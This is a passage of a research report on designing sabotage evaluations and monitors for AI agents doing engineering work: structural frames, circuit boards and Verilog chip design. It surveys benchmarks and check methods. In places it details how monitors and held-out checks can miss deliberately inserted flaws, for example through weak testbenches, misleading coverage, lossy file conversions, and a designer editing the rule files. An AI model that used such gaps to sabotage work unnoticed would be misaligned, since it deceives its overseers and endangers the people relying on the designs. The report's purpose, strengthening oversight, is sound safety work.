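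The strongest recent models read drawings well. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about real infrastructure drawings, each with six options and up to four correct answers. GPT-6 Astra answered 93–95% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 69–76%. Four open-weight models scored 34–64% when given the relevant sheets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses open-ended questions about large drawings. Its overall score of 52.65% was the best of 11 models, and it scored 48.89% on architectural sheets. *LED-BENCH* did not include any GPT-6 model.

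Li and colleagues also tested four models with overlapping close-ups of each sheet added to the full drawing. Average accuracy rose from 36% to 49%, so a monitor that reviews drawings should receive close-ups too.

DXF drawing files sort lines into named layers, such as reinforcement or dimensions, but two files with different layers can look identical when printed. When GPT-6 Astra redrew printed sheets as DXF files, it scored 95.5 out of 100 for the lines but 59.9 when each line also had to be on the right layer. Evaluators should therefore give the monitor the DXF text as well as a picture of the sheet.

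Reading a value is also easier than working out what it should be. When *CivilCADBench* asked models to update a drawing after a change in dimensions, GPT-6 Astra wrote only 48% of the changed values correctly. In one case it calculated the length of a reinforcing bar as 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm and left another bar unchanged, which made every total wrong. A reviewer would need to do the same kind of calculation to notice that a drawing was inconsistent. However, the benchmark compares files with the originals and does not test whether the structures are safe, so the results don't directly measure how well models find unsafe members.

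AEC-Bench is probably the nearest existing collection of seeded flaws. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a test where agents review construction drawings and specifications for injected defects. It could help evaluators test drawing review, but they would still need their own flawed analysis models.

Structural frames are probably one of the more readable fields, at least for small frames, because they can be represented as scripts and structured models. Drawings are suitable if the monitor is among the best current AI models.

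### Project size and honest work

Real structural models are much larger than most test problems. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) states that realistic analyses take hundreds to thousands of modelling steps and that most existing agent systems can handle only a few. The 20 frames in the benchmark by Geng and colleagues include outlines based on Notre-Dame in Paris and a pavilion of the Louvre, but all are two-dimensional and carry the same simple pattern of loads. The frames in the study by Luo and colleagues have two to four storeys and one to three bays. A model of an office building would be three-dimensional and include many combinations of wind, floor and other loads.

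The choice of software also affects realism. OpenSeesPy is convenient for a sandbox because it is open source and runs from a script, and Luo and colleagues ran it on a computer with 16 GB of memory. But many engineering offices use commercial programs such as SAP2000 and ETABS. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 20 frame problems. Working alone, the model wrote correct scripts in 18% of attempts with OpenSees and in none with SAP2000 or ETABS. One reason was that SAP2000 scripts define how a member connects before assigning its section, while GPT-5.2 defined members as it would in OpenSees.

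A purpose-built harness can overcome much of this difficulty. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) reports 90% average accuracy on ten irregular three-dimensional frames, with scripts that SAP2000 can import. In StructureClaw-Bench, the best model in generic mode, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 40.0% of runs, while GLM-5.2 with the full workflow succeeded in 97.3%.

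The harness also affects how many honest errors resemble sabotage. In StructureClaw-Bench, at least 8% of full-workflow runs and at least 38% of generic-mode runs produced results from a model that did not match the reference. If those were the silent failure rates, detecting a 10-point rise would take about 175 runs per condition with the full workflow and 380 in generic mode, before allowing for repeated tasks. The true rates may differ, because some mismatched models are valid and some invalid ones may never reach the client as finished designs.

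Geng and colleagues give examples of honest errors that could look deliberate. They corrected the syntax errors in scripts written by Llama-3.3 70B, an older and smaller model, and plotted the frames. In one frame, the model had built each bay separately, so neighbouring bays shared no nodes. Frames like this can look continuous in a picture even though the analysis treats their parts as disconnected. A monitor could miss the problem if it sees only the picture, or mistake it for sabotage if it reads the script.

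Models can therefore do honest work on small frames with a good harness, but there is little evidence that they can design a whole building. The field is moderately realistic because the files and solvers are real, but most of the tested structures are small. Asking the model to size the members of one floor within a complete building would keep the files realistic and the work manageable.

### What a frame model leaves out

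On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into its crowded atrium. The official investigation, the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), counted 113 deaths; the Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* gives 114. The investigators concluded that the most probable cause was weak connections between the walkways' beams and the steel rods that held them up.

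The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original drawings, continuous rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beams to the second-floor beams, and each beam rested on its own nuts and washers. If each walkway placed a load P on a rod, the connection under the fourth-floor beam had to carry only P, because the load from the lower walkway went straight up the rod.

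The steel fabricator's shop drawings, which show a workshop how to make the parts, replaced each continuous rod with two. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from that beam to the second-floor beam. The connection under the fourth-floor beam now had to carry the load of both walkways, 2P.

A simple frame model would show almost no difference between the two arrangements, because it joins the rods and the beam at a node that has no strength limit. In both versions the upper rod carries 2P, the lower rod carries P, and the beams bend in nearly the same way. Every member could have the same utilisation before and after the change, even though the force on the connection doubled.

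The connection was inadequate even before the change. The National Bureau of Standards estimated that the original arrangement would have had about 60% of the capacity expected under the city's building code. With the revised rods, the walkways collapsed when the load on a fourth-floor connection was at most 31% of that expected capacity.

The change also got through reviews by the contractor, structural engineer and architect, whose review stamps were on the shop drawings. The Online Ethics Center dates the change to January and February 1979, more than two years before the collapse. STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* adds that the rods' steel had a yield strength of 36 ksi (about 248 MPa), although the design called for 60 ksi (about 414 MPa). The National Bureau of Standards did not consider the quality of the materials a significant factor in starting the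 collapse. Even so, an analysis that used the design value would have overstated the strength of the installed rods.

The collapse was an accident, but it shows that evaluators cannot treat a passing frame analysis as proof of a sound design. They can require the designer to submit connection details along with the frame. The held-out check would then calculate the force on each connection from the final drawings and compare it with the connection's strength. Limiting the task to a few standard bolted and welded connections would make this practical, because engineers have formulas for them. Evaluators should rerun the whole check if the drawings change after the analysis.

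Results should transfer reasonably well to choosing member sizes, since engineering offices use the same kind of analysis and code checks. They should transfer poorly to connections and late changes unless the tasks include both. A monitor could get a perfect score on an evaluation based only on frame models even if it would have approved the revised Hyatt Regency rods.

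## Printed circuit boards

A circuit-board design consists mostly of connections, whereas a frame model can leave out the connections between members. A free program can check a board's copper tracks against dozens of geometric rules in seconds, but checking whether the finished circuit works as intended is much harder to automate.

### From schematic to copper

The schematic is a circuit diagram that shows each component as a symbol with pins, and lines between the pins that should be connected. Lines labeled with the same name also count as connected. Design software turns the schematic into a netlist, which lists the components and the nets. A net is a set of pins that are electrically connected, such as all the pins that go to ground.

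The layout gives each component a position on the board and a pattern of metal contacts called pads. Routing means drawing copper tracks between the pads of each net while keeping different nets apart. Most boards have at least two copper layers, and tracks change layers through plated holes called vias.

KiCad, an open-source program, covers all of these stages. It stores designs as text, and Python scripts can control it. Many firms use commercial programs such as Altium Designer or Cadence's OrCAD, which offer similar editing operations but have their own file formats.

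### What each check covers

An electrical-rule check examines the schematic for faults such as short circuits and illegal connections between pins. A design-rule check measures track spacing, copper width and hole size in the layout, and detects missing connections. A layout-versus-schematic test checks that the copper joins the same pins as the schematic.

SPICE, which dates from the early 1970s, is a program that simulates how a circuit behaves, and engineers now use several descendants of it. It relies on the fact that the currents flowing into any net must add up to zero. For a circuit of resistors and steady current sources, this gives one equation per net, which together take the form

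G v = i,

where v lists the voltages of the nets, G holds the conductances between them and i lists the currents that the sources supply. The equation has the same form as the one for a structural frame. Transistors and diodes don't respond in proportion to voltage, so SPICE has to solve for them by repeated approximation. For changing signals, it repeats the calculation at many small steps in time.

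Suppose a brief asks for a 3.3 V supply for a microcontroller (a small computer on a chip) that tolerates at most 3.6 V. The designer uses a common type of adjustable regulator, whose output depends on two resistors:

V = 1.25 × (1 + R₂/R₁).

With R₁ = 240 Ω and R₂ = 390 Ω, the output is 3.28 V. If R₂ is 720 Ω, as it would be on a board with a 5 V supply, the output is 5.0 V and will probably destroy the microcontroller.

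| Check | Result for the 5 V board | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical rules | Pass | Every power pin has a supply |
| Layout versus schematic | Pass | The copper matches the diagram |
| Design rules | Pass | Both resistor values come in the same size of part |
| SPICE | 5.0 V | Fails if the test compares the voltage with the brief |

A board can therefore pass every geometric rule and still not work. SPICE calculates the voltage correctly in this case, but evaluators have to supply the 3.3 V limit from the brief.

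Some requirements concern security rather than voltages. Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce (2025), in *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test*, cite a 2025 vulnerability in which an exposed debugging port let attackers take over a device. The port was not a functional fault, so the board would have passed an ordinary test. A held-out check can catch this kind of problem only if the brief includes a rule about debugging ports.

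### Routing real boards

*PCBWorld* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which models route boards with KiCad's own engine. It runs without a screen, is controlled through 58 Python commands, and can process many boards in parallel. An agent selects a net, starts a track at a pad and extends it point by point, while the engine pushes other tracks aside or routes around them.

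KiCad defines 62 design-rule checks, and the benchmark counts violations of 38. These are the 35 that KiCad treats as errors by default, plus three warnings that would make a routed board invalid, such as a track with a loose end. Most of the other 24 cover things a routing agent cannot change. In a sabotage evaluation the designer may control more of the board, so evaluators should consider restoring several of these checks, including those for missing components and overly narrow copper connections. They should also run the held-out check with their own copy of the design rules, because the rules are stored in the project's files, where the designer may be able to change them.

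The benchmark includes 679 real open-source boards in KiCad's native format. Song and colleagues kept only boards whose original routing was complete and free of violations, so each layout is known to be geometrically sound. The largest board has 2,103 pads, and some have eight copper layers. These files are a good source of realistic designs for an audit test, although an engineer would still have to confirm that the circuits work.

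The experiments covered much smaller boards. A board passed cleanly only if it had every connection complete and broke no rules. Every method except the fixed routing programs had five attempts, and the benchmark scored the best one.

| Method | Synthetic boards (8–21 pads) | 99 small real boards (6–31 pads) | 10 larger real boards (31–100 pads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting, a conventional routing program | 100% | 80% | 78% |
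| Small neural network trained on synthetic boards | 100% | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 65% | 0% |

The other three language models also scored 0% on the larger boards. Only ten boards were tested, so a model that could route a quarter of such boards might still fail all ten. GPT-5.4 completed 62% of the connections on these boards, but each attempt took about 14 minutes, compared with ten seconds for Freerouting. Nobody has reported results for the 292 boards with more than 100 pads, which Song and colleagues left for future work.

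GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better. The prompts may also have held it back. According to the appendix, they described the current board and any rejected move but left out the list of rule violations. An engineer would have that list, so the designer in a sabotage evaluation should have it too.

GPT-5.4 did much better with access to the engine. On the small real boards, its clean-pass rate fell from 65% to 19% when it had to plan all its moves in advance, and to 2% when it wrote the tracks directly into the board file. A sandbox should therefore provide KiCad's routing commands or, for larger boards, a program such as Freerouting. The model could still choose the components, connections and track widths, which matter most to whether the circuit works.

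Circuit boards do well on realism. The native files, the software and the design rules come from real projects, and the benchmark includes boards of a realistic size. However, open-source boards may differ from commercial ones, and the environment does not represent copper pours, the large filled areas that many boards use for ground.

### Checking whether the circuit works

Researchers disagree about how to check a circuit's function. *HWE-Bench* combines static rules with SPICE circuit simulation. Its 300 tasks come from open-source projects. For each one, the model receives a functional description and datasheets (the manufacturers' component specifications). The model divides the circuit into modules, chooses components, connects the pins within each module and then joins the modules.

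The static check compares these connections with rules written for each design. For the simulation, experts built a working reference circuit and put it into a test script. The script runs the model's netlist in LTspice, a widely used version of SPICE, and checks whether the voltages and currents at chosen points stay within set limits.

The average pass rates given earlier overstate how good the designs were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with averages of 77.7% for the rules and 67.9% for the simulation, but only 8.15% of its designs were correct overall. If those averages were shares of whole designs, at least 45% of the designs would have passed both checks. Probably the averages count individual tests within each design, or the overall score includes further requirements. Evaluators need the whole-design figure because one wrong connection can ruin a board.

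*SchGen* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) does not use SPICE, arguing that most board schematics contain components with no suitable SPICE model and that simulation works better for small analog circuits. *PCB-QA* (Srinivasan, Tan et al., 2026) supports this argument. Its script for automatically simulating eight open-source boards had to leave out the integrated circuits. *HWE-Bench* gives little detail on how its experts modelled such chips.

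Luo and colleagues trained a model called SchGen to write schematics and evaluated its designs with KiCad's electrical-rule check and expert review. The designs ran without software errors and had no critical rule violations in 82% of cases. Two experts reviewed a sample of 100 and judged 60.5% functionally correct. The difference between these figures is not a reliable estimate of the rate of silent failures, because experts sometimes accept a larger share of designs than the automatic check does. For the model that SchGen started from, they accepted 17% of designs, while only 11% passed the check.

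A third approach checks the structure of the circuit without simulating it. Zou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PCBSchemaGen*, use a language model to extract each chip's pins from its datasheet and assign each pin one of 32 roles, such as power input. An ordinary program then applies five layers of checks to a finished schematic:

- basic electrical rules
- whether connected pins have compatible roles
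- whether each type of component has the connections it needs
- whether the circuit contains the expected arrangement, based on manufacturers' application notes
- whether the power connections are valid.

To test this checker, engineers judged 300 designs, half of them accepted by the checker and half rejected, without seeing its verdicts. The reported rates imply that the engineers found faults in ten of the 150 accepted designs (6.7%) and approved four of the 150 rejected ones (2.7%). That is a good result for a program that needs neither a reference design nor a simulation. However, the engineers were judging schematics, so they too could have missed faults that appear only on a built board.

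Zou and colleagues also used the electrical-rule layer alone, which raised the pass rate from 88.1% to 98.3% on easy tasks and from 72.4% to 84.9% on the rest. This suggests that at least one design in ten passes the basic check but fails a fuller one. A sabotage evaluation needs this gap between its visible and held-out checks.

Evaluators can combine SPICE, which suits power supplies, filters and amplifiers, with structural rules, which suit the digital connections between chips. In the regulator example, a structural check could confirm that both resistors are present and correctly connected, but detecting the wrong voltage would require an additional calculation. A task could cover one section of a board, with a simulation model for every component whose behaviour the brief specifies.

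Programs can check a board's geometry very reliably. They can also check the function of small, well-specified circuits, but no published method does this for whole boards in general.

### Whether models can do the honest task

Current models can design many schematics if they get feedback. Zou and colleagues had models write Python code that a program converts into a KiCad schematic. GPT-5.4 passed 94.0% of runs on 62 tasks the researchers wrote and 79.3% on 165 tasks from open-source schematics. Nearly half of the open-source tasks were hard, typically with at least six chips, more than 40 components or more than 60 nets. GPT-5.4 passed 70.7% of runs on those hard tasks.

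Each run allowed up to four calls to the model, and after each failure the checker reported which pins were wrong. Across nine models, the average pass rate on the open-source tasks rose from 16.7% after one call to 38.7% after four. As in the structural study with repair, the same checker was used for feedback and scoring, so a sabotage evaluation would need held-out checks.

The gap between these results and the 8% in *HWE-Bench* may reflect differences in the tasks and models. Zou and colleagues tell the model which components to use and give it structured information about their pins, as well as feedback. In *HWE-Bench*, the model has to assign the components itself and repair the result without feedback from a checker. *HWE-Bench* also tested older models, including GPT-5.2, which produced a fully correct design in 6.58% of cases. In the study by Luo and colleagues, experts judged half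 of GPT-5.2's circuits functionally correct, but these circuits were mostly smaller.

Many of the honest errors in *HWE-Bench* involved pins without one obvious purpose. Models nearly always correctly connected pins with clear names, such as clock pins. But the models often left out connections on chips with several ground pins, or assigned conflicting functions to a pin that can perform only one of its functions at a time.

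Ten of the 150 designs that the checker accepted were faulty, which also gives a rough idea of the rate of silent failures. If the same share (6.7%) of GPT-5.4's accepted designs on the open-source tasks were faulty, about 5% of its runs would end in a silent failure. Detecting a 10-percentage-point rise from that baseline would take roughly 140 runs per condition, before allowing for repeated tasks. The true baseline depends on the model and on what the held-out checks cover.

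When Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write raw KiCad schematics, only 10.5% were valid, compared with 67.9% when it used short Python commands that place components and join pins by name. Raw files contain many coordinates and formatting details that have nothing to do with the circuit, so the sandbox should let the model work in code and then convert that code to the native file automatically.

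When they try to do the work well, language models can design circuit board schematics well enough to pass the test of honest ability. They can't yet pass it for routing on their own, except on boards with a few dozen pads.

### File formats and the monitor

A monitor also needs a format it can read. Srinivasan, Tan and colleagues wrote 480 yes/no questions about eight open-source boards, which range from a fan controller with 25 components to a farming robot with 262. A third of the questions are about connections, such as whether a chip is connected to ground. Another third require a datasheet, for instance to find a component's maximum temperature. The rest are about simulated voltages and currents.

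They compared two text formats on the full set. One consisted of a schematic netlist and a SPICE netlist, both exported directly from KiCad. The other was a simplified version in JSON, a common format for labelled data. This version groups components and nets by schematic page and leaves out details such as where each symbol sits.

| Model | KiCad exports | Simplified JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 86% | 93% |
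| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 55% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 48% | 84% |

GPT-5.4 Nano also answered a quarter of the questions from PDFs of the schematics and got 43% of those right. It did best on questions about connections (57%) and worst on questions about simulated behaviour (33%), which is unsurprising because a schematic doesn't show simulation results.

The table overstates the effect of the format, because the two sets of files contain different information. The JSON version includes the results of a SPICE simulation, while the KiCad exports contain only the instructions for running one. Srinivasan, Tan and colleagues partly separated the effect of the format from the effect of the information by mixing the files on a quarter of the questions.

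| Netlist format | Simulation results included | Gemini | Claude | GPT-5.4 Nano | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiCad | No | 83% | 75% | 48% | 45% |
| KiCad | Yes | 83% | 79% | 60% | 62% |
| JSON | No | 70% | 69% | 68% | 53% |
| JSON | Yes | 92% | 91% | 89% | 79% |

When the models had the simulation results, changing the netlist to JSON improved accuracy by 9 to 29 points. Without the results, JSON helped the two weaker models but lowered Claude's accuracy by six points and Gemini's by 13. The sample had only 120 questions, so Claude's drop could be chance, but Gemini's is less likely to be. Simplifying the netlist therefore seems to help only sometimes, and evaluators should test the formats on their own monitor.

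The answers are also unbalanced. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 64% of the correct answers are yes, so a program that always answered yes would score about the same. GPT-5.4 Nano and Llama scored lower than that with the KiCad exports. In most of their errors they answered no to a true statement, and GPT-5.4 Nano recognised only 29% of the true statements. A monitor with the same tendency would report that connections were missing when they were present, which would raise many false alarms on honest designs.

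Inputs for the most complex boards reached about 100,000 tokens, so the researchers gave the models tools for extracting the relevant components and nets. Even with these tools, Llama could not process the KiCad exports for the farming robot, and its score excludes those failures. Datasheet questions were the hardest category with JSON, which matters because a reviewer often needs the datasheet to tell whether a component is suitable.

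Answering these questions is still much easier than finding flaws, because each question names the component or signal to look at and the property to check. The benchmark therefore corresponds to the factual questions in the three-step readability test, which come before any review. In the regulator example, a monitor might correctly confirm that the resistor is 720 Ω but never calculate the output voltage. *PCB-QA* also reports no scores for models without the files, so it is unclear how many answers they could guess from convention.

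None of its questions tests the copper layout. Song and colleagues mention PCB-Bench, a separate set of questions on placement and routing. It would be a sensible starting point for evaluators who want the monitor to review layouts. The monitor may also need a program that calculates gaps and widths from the layout file.

Evaluators who convert files should also compare the converted versions of each flawed design and its sound original. If the two are identical, the conversion has removed the flaw and no monitor could find it. It is probably safest to provide the simplified netlist and the simulation results, along with the native files and tools for searching them. With that support, schematics are readable enough for a sabotage evaluation, but this has not been shown for layouts.

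### From the file to a working board

Real boards go through more checks than a sandbox can reproduce. Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce describe electrical probe tests on the bare board, optical or X-ray inspection after assembly, and functional tests once the board is installed. A probe test that compares the copper with the design files would pass the 5 V board, because the manufacturer built what the files specified. A functional test would probably reveal the wrong voltage at once, but only after someone had paid for the boards.

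Other faults take longer to appear. Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce also cite a 2025 recall of Medtronic ventilators over failing capacitors on a circuit board, and a recall of Ford vehicles whose battery junction box could short-circuit and overheat. They don't establish whether the designs were at fault, but the cases show that serious board defects can pass testing and reach customers.

The work is also often divided among several companies. A sandbox monitor may see the brief, schematic and layout together, while a board manufacturer may receive only the layout and so cannot tell what voltage the customer wanted. Evaluators could repeat the review with only the files each company would normally receive.

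Evidence from built boards is scarce. Zou and colleagues took a 5,000 W power converter from a generated schematic to a fabricated prototype, though the layout and fabrication were done outside their system. This shows that generated design files can be used in a real workflow, but one prototype is not enough to estimate how often such designs fail.

Results should transfer fairly well to reviews of components and connections on small boards, because engineers use the same kinds of schematics, netlists and rule checks. They should transfer less well to faults that depend on heat, electrical interference or ageing, unless evaluators add simulations or measurements of those effects.

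## Register-transfer-level chip design

Engineers design digital chips by writing code, which suits language models. It also makes the designs easier to check, because software can sometimes prove that a design meets a requirement for every possible input. But a proof covers only the requirements that somebody has written down, so much of the work of building a chip sandbox is writing them.

### From code to gates

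Register-transfer-level (RTL) code describes how the bits stored in a chip's registers change at each clock tick. Engineers write it mainly in Verilog, its extension SystemVerilog, or VHDL. A counter needs little more than one line that adds 1 to a register at each tick.

A synthesis program translates the code into a gate-level netlist, which lists logic gates, flip-flops and the wires between them, much as a board's netlist lists components and nets. Logic gates compute simple functions such as AND and OR, and each flip-flop holds one bit. Other programs then place the gates and flip-flops and route the wires to produce the layout from which a factory makes the chip.

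### What each check can prove

Suppose the task is to design a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255 and caps the result at 255. The submitted circuit wraps around to 0 after 255, so 200 + 100 gives 44.

Designers usually start with lint, a program that reads the code without running it and flags suspicious constructs, such as a signal with two sources. They then simulate the design with a testbench, which supplies inputs and compares the outputs with expected values. Coverage measures how much of the code or its behaviour the tests exercised. An assertion is a rule that the simulator checks at every tick, such as "the output is 255 whenever the sum exceeds 255".

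Formal tools analyze all inputs at once instead of trying them one by one. Equivalence checking compares two designs, and property proving checks one design against an assertion.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it needs | Result for the wrapping adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint | The code contains none of the listed bad patterns | A set of rules | Pass |
| Simulation | The outputs are right for the inputs tried | A testbench with correct answers | Fail, if any test sum exceeds 255 |
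| Coverage | The tests reached the chosen lines or conditions | A list of what to reach | 100% of lines after one test |
| Assertions in simulation | No input tried broke the rule | A written rule | Fail, if any test sum exceeds 255 |
| Formal equivalence | Two designs give the same outputs for every input sequence | A trusted reference | Fail against a correct adder |
| Property proving | No input sequence can break the rule | A written rule | Fail, with an example such as 200 + 100 |

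The coverage result is the most misleading. The faulty code has no line that deals with large sums, so a single test such as 20 + 30 reaches every line. Equivalence checking can also mislead if evaluators compare the code with the netlist synthesised from it. The two will match, which shows only that the synthesis program translated the code correctly.

Equivalence checking is too strict for some design briefs. If the designer may choose how many clock cycles an answer takes, a correct design can differ from the reference in some cycles and fail the check. Evaluators can instead prove a property, such as that the correct sum appears within four cycles of a request.

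A chip may run for billions of ticks, and formal tools often cover them all by induction. Let P(t) mean that the rule holds at tick t. The tool proves that P holds for the first k ticks after a reset, and that

P(t), P(t + 1), …, P(t + k − 1) together imply P(t + k)

for every t. The rule then holds forever. If the tool cannot prove the implication, the rule may still be true, because the tool may have started from a combination of register values that the chip can never reach.

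### The Pentium division bug

In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions because the lookup table in its division circuit was missing some entries. The error was accidental, and Intel's testing had not caught it.

Intel estimated that one in 9 billion random divisions would give a wrong result. If q is the chance that one random test exposes a bug, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

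(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq).

If each test has a 1 in 9 billion chance of triggering the bug, a billion tests will miss it with probability e^(−1/9), or about 89%. A 95% chance of catching it requires ln(20) × 9 billion tests, or about 27 billion. A simulator running 1,000 divisions a second would need around 310 days to complete them.

Exhaustive testing is possible for the small adder, which has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, but a circuit with two 64-bit inputs has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs. Tests aimed at each entry of the lookup table would need far fewer runs than random tests, but the tester has to know to target the table. Proving a property of the circuit's output doesn't require that knowledge. For whole-number division, the property could be that the dividend equals the quotient times the divisor plus a remainder smaller than the divisor. But wide multiplication and division circuits are among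 the hardest for automatic proof tools to verify.

Evaluators who relied on random simulation could label such a design fault-free. If a monitor then found the fault, they would count its correct answer as a false alarm.

### Open tools and weak testbenches

Free command-line tools cover the whole sequence of checks. Verilator does linting, fast simulation and coverage, and Icarus Verilog is another widely used simulator. Yosys synthesises code into gates, and SymbiYosys uses Yosys and a set of solvers to prove properties.

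These proofs are quick on small designs. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, had language models rewrite gate-level netlists as compact RTL and used tools built on Yosys to prove each result equivalent to the original. Each run's two final proofs together took a median of 2 seconds and at most 251 seconds. The researchers then rechecked 187 of the proven results by other methods, including SymbiYosys. These checks confirmed 182 and timed out on the other five.

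Nearly all of those designs had fewer than 5,000 gates, and each used a single clock. Proofs become slower as designs grow, so a sandbox needs a time limit and a third verdict, "unknown", for proofs that exceed it. Evaluators should drop or simplify a task if many designs receive that verdict.

Simulation is the fallback, and published testbenches are weaker than they look. *GateTruth* (2026) measured them by mutation testing, which makes small changes to a correct design and counts how many of the changed versions the testbench rejects. The audited testbenches rejected only about 56% of the changed versions overall. The median rate per design was higher, at 71–74%, so a minority of poor testbenches pulled the total down. Some of the changes probably didn't affect the circuit's behavior, and the testbenches were right to accept those. Even so, anyone who borrows a benchmark's testbench as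 a held-out check should measure its miss rate first.

Testbenches can also raise false alarms. In the same audit, a clock generator failed 20 tests because its testbench read the clock at the instant it changed. Verilog does not define which happens first, so another simulator might have reported no failures. Running the approved designs through both Verilator and Icarus would expose many such problems.

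If a language model writes the missing tests, they may reflect that model's reading of the task, as Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, a survey of 115 systems in which language models do chip-design work. For example, if the designing model thinks the adder should wrap, its tests will expect 44. Someone working only from the brief should therefore write the held-out tests and properties.

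RTL is easier to check than frames or boards, at least for blocks of a few thousand gates. With a complete set of properties or a trusted reference, an evaluator can establish whether such a block behaves as the brief requires, and neither of the other two fields has a check as strong. For larger designs, the result depends on the quality of the testbench.

### How well models write Verilog

Scores on Verilog benchmarks range from perfect to very poor. VerilogEval is a set of 156 short problems drawn from a teaching website. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.3 solved 86.2% of the problems in VerilogEval's second version in the first round and 100% after further rounds. But the agent ran the benchmark's own evaluator after each edit and kept going until a design passed, so the same check both guided its work and produced its score.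 The result also doesn't measure silent failures, because the evaluator flagged every failed design to the agent.

Another weakness of VerilogEval is that most commercial models were probably trained on its problems. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) cites a study that used statistical signs of memorisation and found near-100% contamination of the benchmark across most of these models.

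Models do much worse on less familiar problems. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) tested eight models on 420 designs. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a correct design from an ordinary-language specification 23.1% of the time. On 108 debugging tasks, the top score was 12.0%, even though the models were told which region contained the bug. Several of the models were old when the benchmark appeared, and current ones would probably score higher.

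CVDP, Nvidia's set of 783 chip design and verification problems, is closer to daily engineering work. It includes 166 tasks in which an agent edits files and runs tools. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) reports that the best earlier result on a 302-problem subset was 33.56%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single attempt. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (March 2026) still described leading models' scores on CVDP as relatively low. 187 of the problems need a commercial simulator, which makes the benchmark awkward to reuse in a sandbox built on free tools. *GateTruth* found no usable reference designs in the public release, so evaluators would have to write their own designs to run equivalence checks.

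Pass rates depend heavily on the choice of hardware language. Knechtel and colleagues describe a comparison of six languages over 202 tasks in which 83–88% of Verilog designs passed simulation, against 3–10% of designs in a version of C made for hardware. Changing only a model's sampling settings also moved the pass rate of some open models by up to 25.5 points, and the best settings for one benchmark did not carry over to another. A pilot should therefore fix these settings along with the model and harness.

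Models can do honest work on single Verilog modules, which is enough for an agent test. Their ability to design a large block from a written specification is much less certain. No study described here reports how often models declare a faulty module finished when they can't see the scoring tests. A pilot would have to measure that rate before anyone could calculate the number of runs needed.

### Hardware trojans

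A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design, usually one that stays dormant until a rare condition activates it. Researchers have worked on detecting trojans for well over a decade.

*TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how well general-purpose language models find trojans, using 14 trojaned versions of three small designs (a memory controller, a serial port and an encryption core). GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 each found all 14 trojans. GPT-4o and Gemini raised no false alarms, while Llama raised four. After the researchers renamed the variables and restructured the code without changing what it did, Gemini still found all 14, but GPT-4o and Llama each found 12, and Llama's false alarms rose to six.

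With only 14 cases, a model that misses about 20% of trojans could still get a perfect score. The test also included no clean designs, so it did not measure how often the models would wrongly flag one. The models were better at noticing a trojan than at locating it. In the original code, 98% of the lines that GPT-4o marked as the trigger were correct, but only 32% of the lines it marked as the harmful part were.

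*TrojanLoC* works on a much larger scale. GPT-4.1 wrote the trojaned versions, starting from about 4,000 clean designs. A language model trained on hardware code then turned each module, and each line within it, into a list of numbers, and a conventional classifier learned to separate the clean from the trojaned. The study reports results as F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of trojans found):

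F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.99 for trojaned modules. For individual trojan lines, the best F1 was 0.89, or 0.93 when averaged with the score for clean lines. GPT-4o, which read the code without special training, scored 0.96 on modules.

These figures depend heavily on the proportion of modules that contained a trojan, which was about 80%. GPT-4o's precision of 0.99 and recall of 0.94 imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 4% of the clean modules, about the same rate as the best specialised classifiers. If ten of 1,000 modules contained trojans, GPT-4o would find nine of them and also flag about 40 clean modules, so four out of five alarms would be false. That is still better than many of the reviewers in *RTLReviewBench*.

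A trojan also differs in kind from a missed requirement. *TrojanLoC* gives its detectors the code without a brief, so they can only judge whether the code looks malicious. The wrapping adder doesn't look malicious. It would be correct under a different brief, so a monitor has to compare it with the requirement to see that it is wrong. Trojan collections are useful for testing whether a monitor can spot suspicious code, but evaluators will need to write examples of missed requirements themselves.

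### Reading or familiarity

A detector can score highly on a public trojan set by recognising the designs, the style of the trojans or the editing habits of whoever inserted them. *TrojanLoC* includes four trojaned versions of each clean design, but does not state that all five versions were kept together when the modules were split into 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the split was random, the chance that a test module had none of its four siblings in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the classifiers would have seen another version of nearly every test design. GPT-4.1 rewrote only the trojaned designs, so the classifiers may also have learned to recognise its edits. Having GPT-4.1 make harmless edits to the clean designs would remove that clue.

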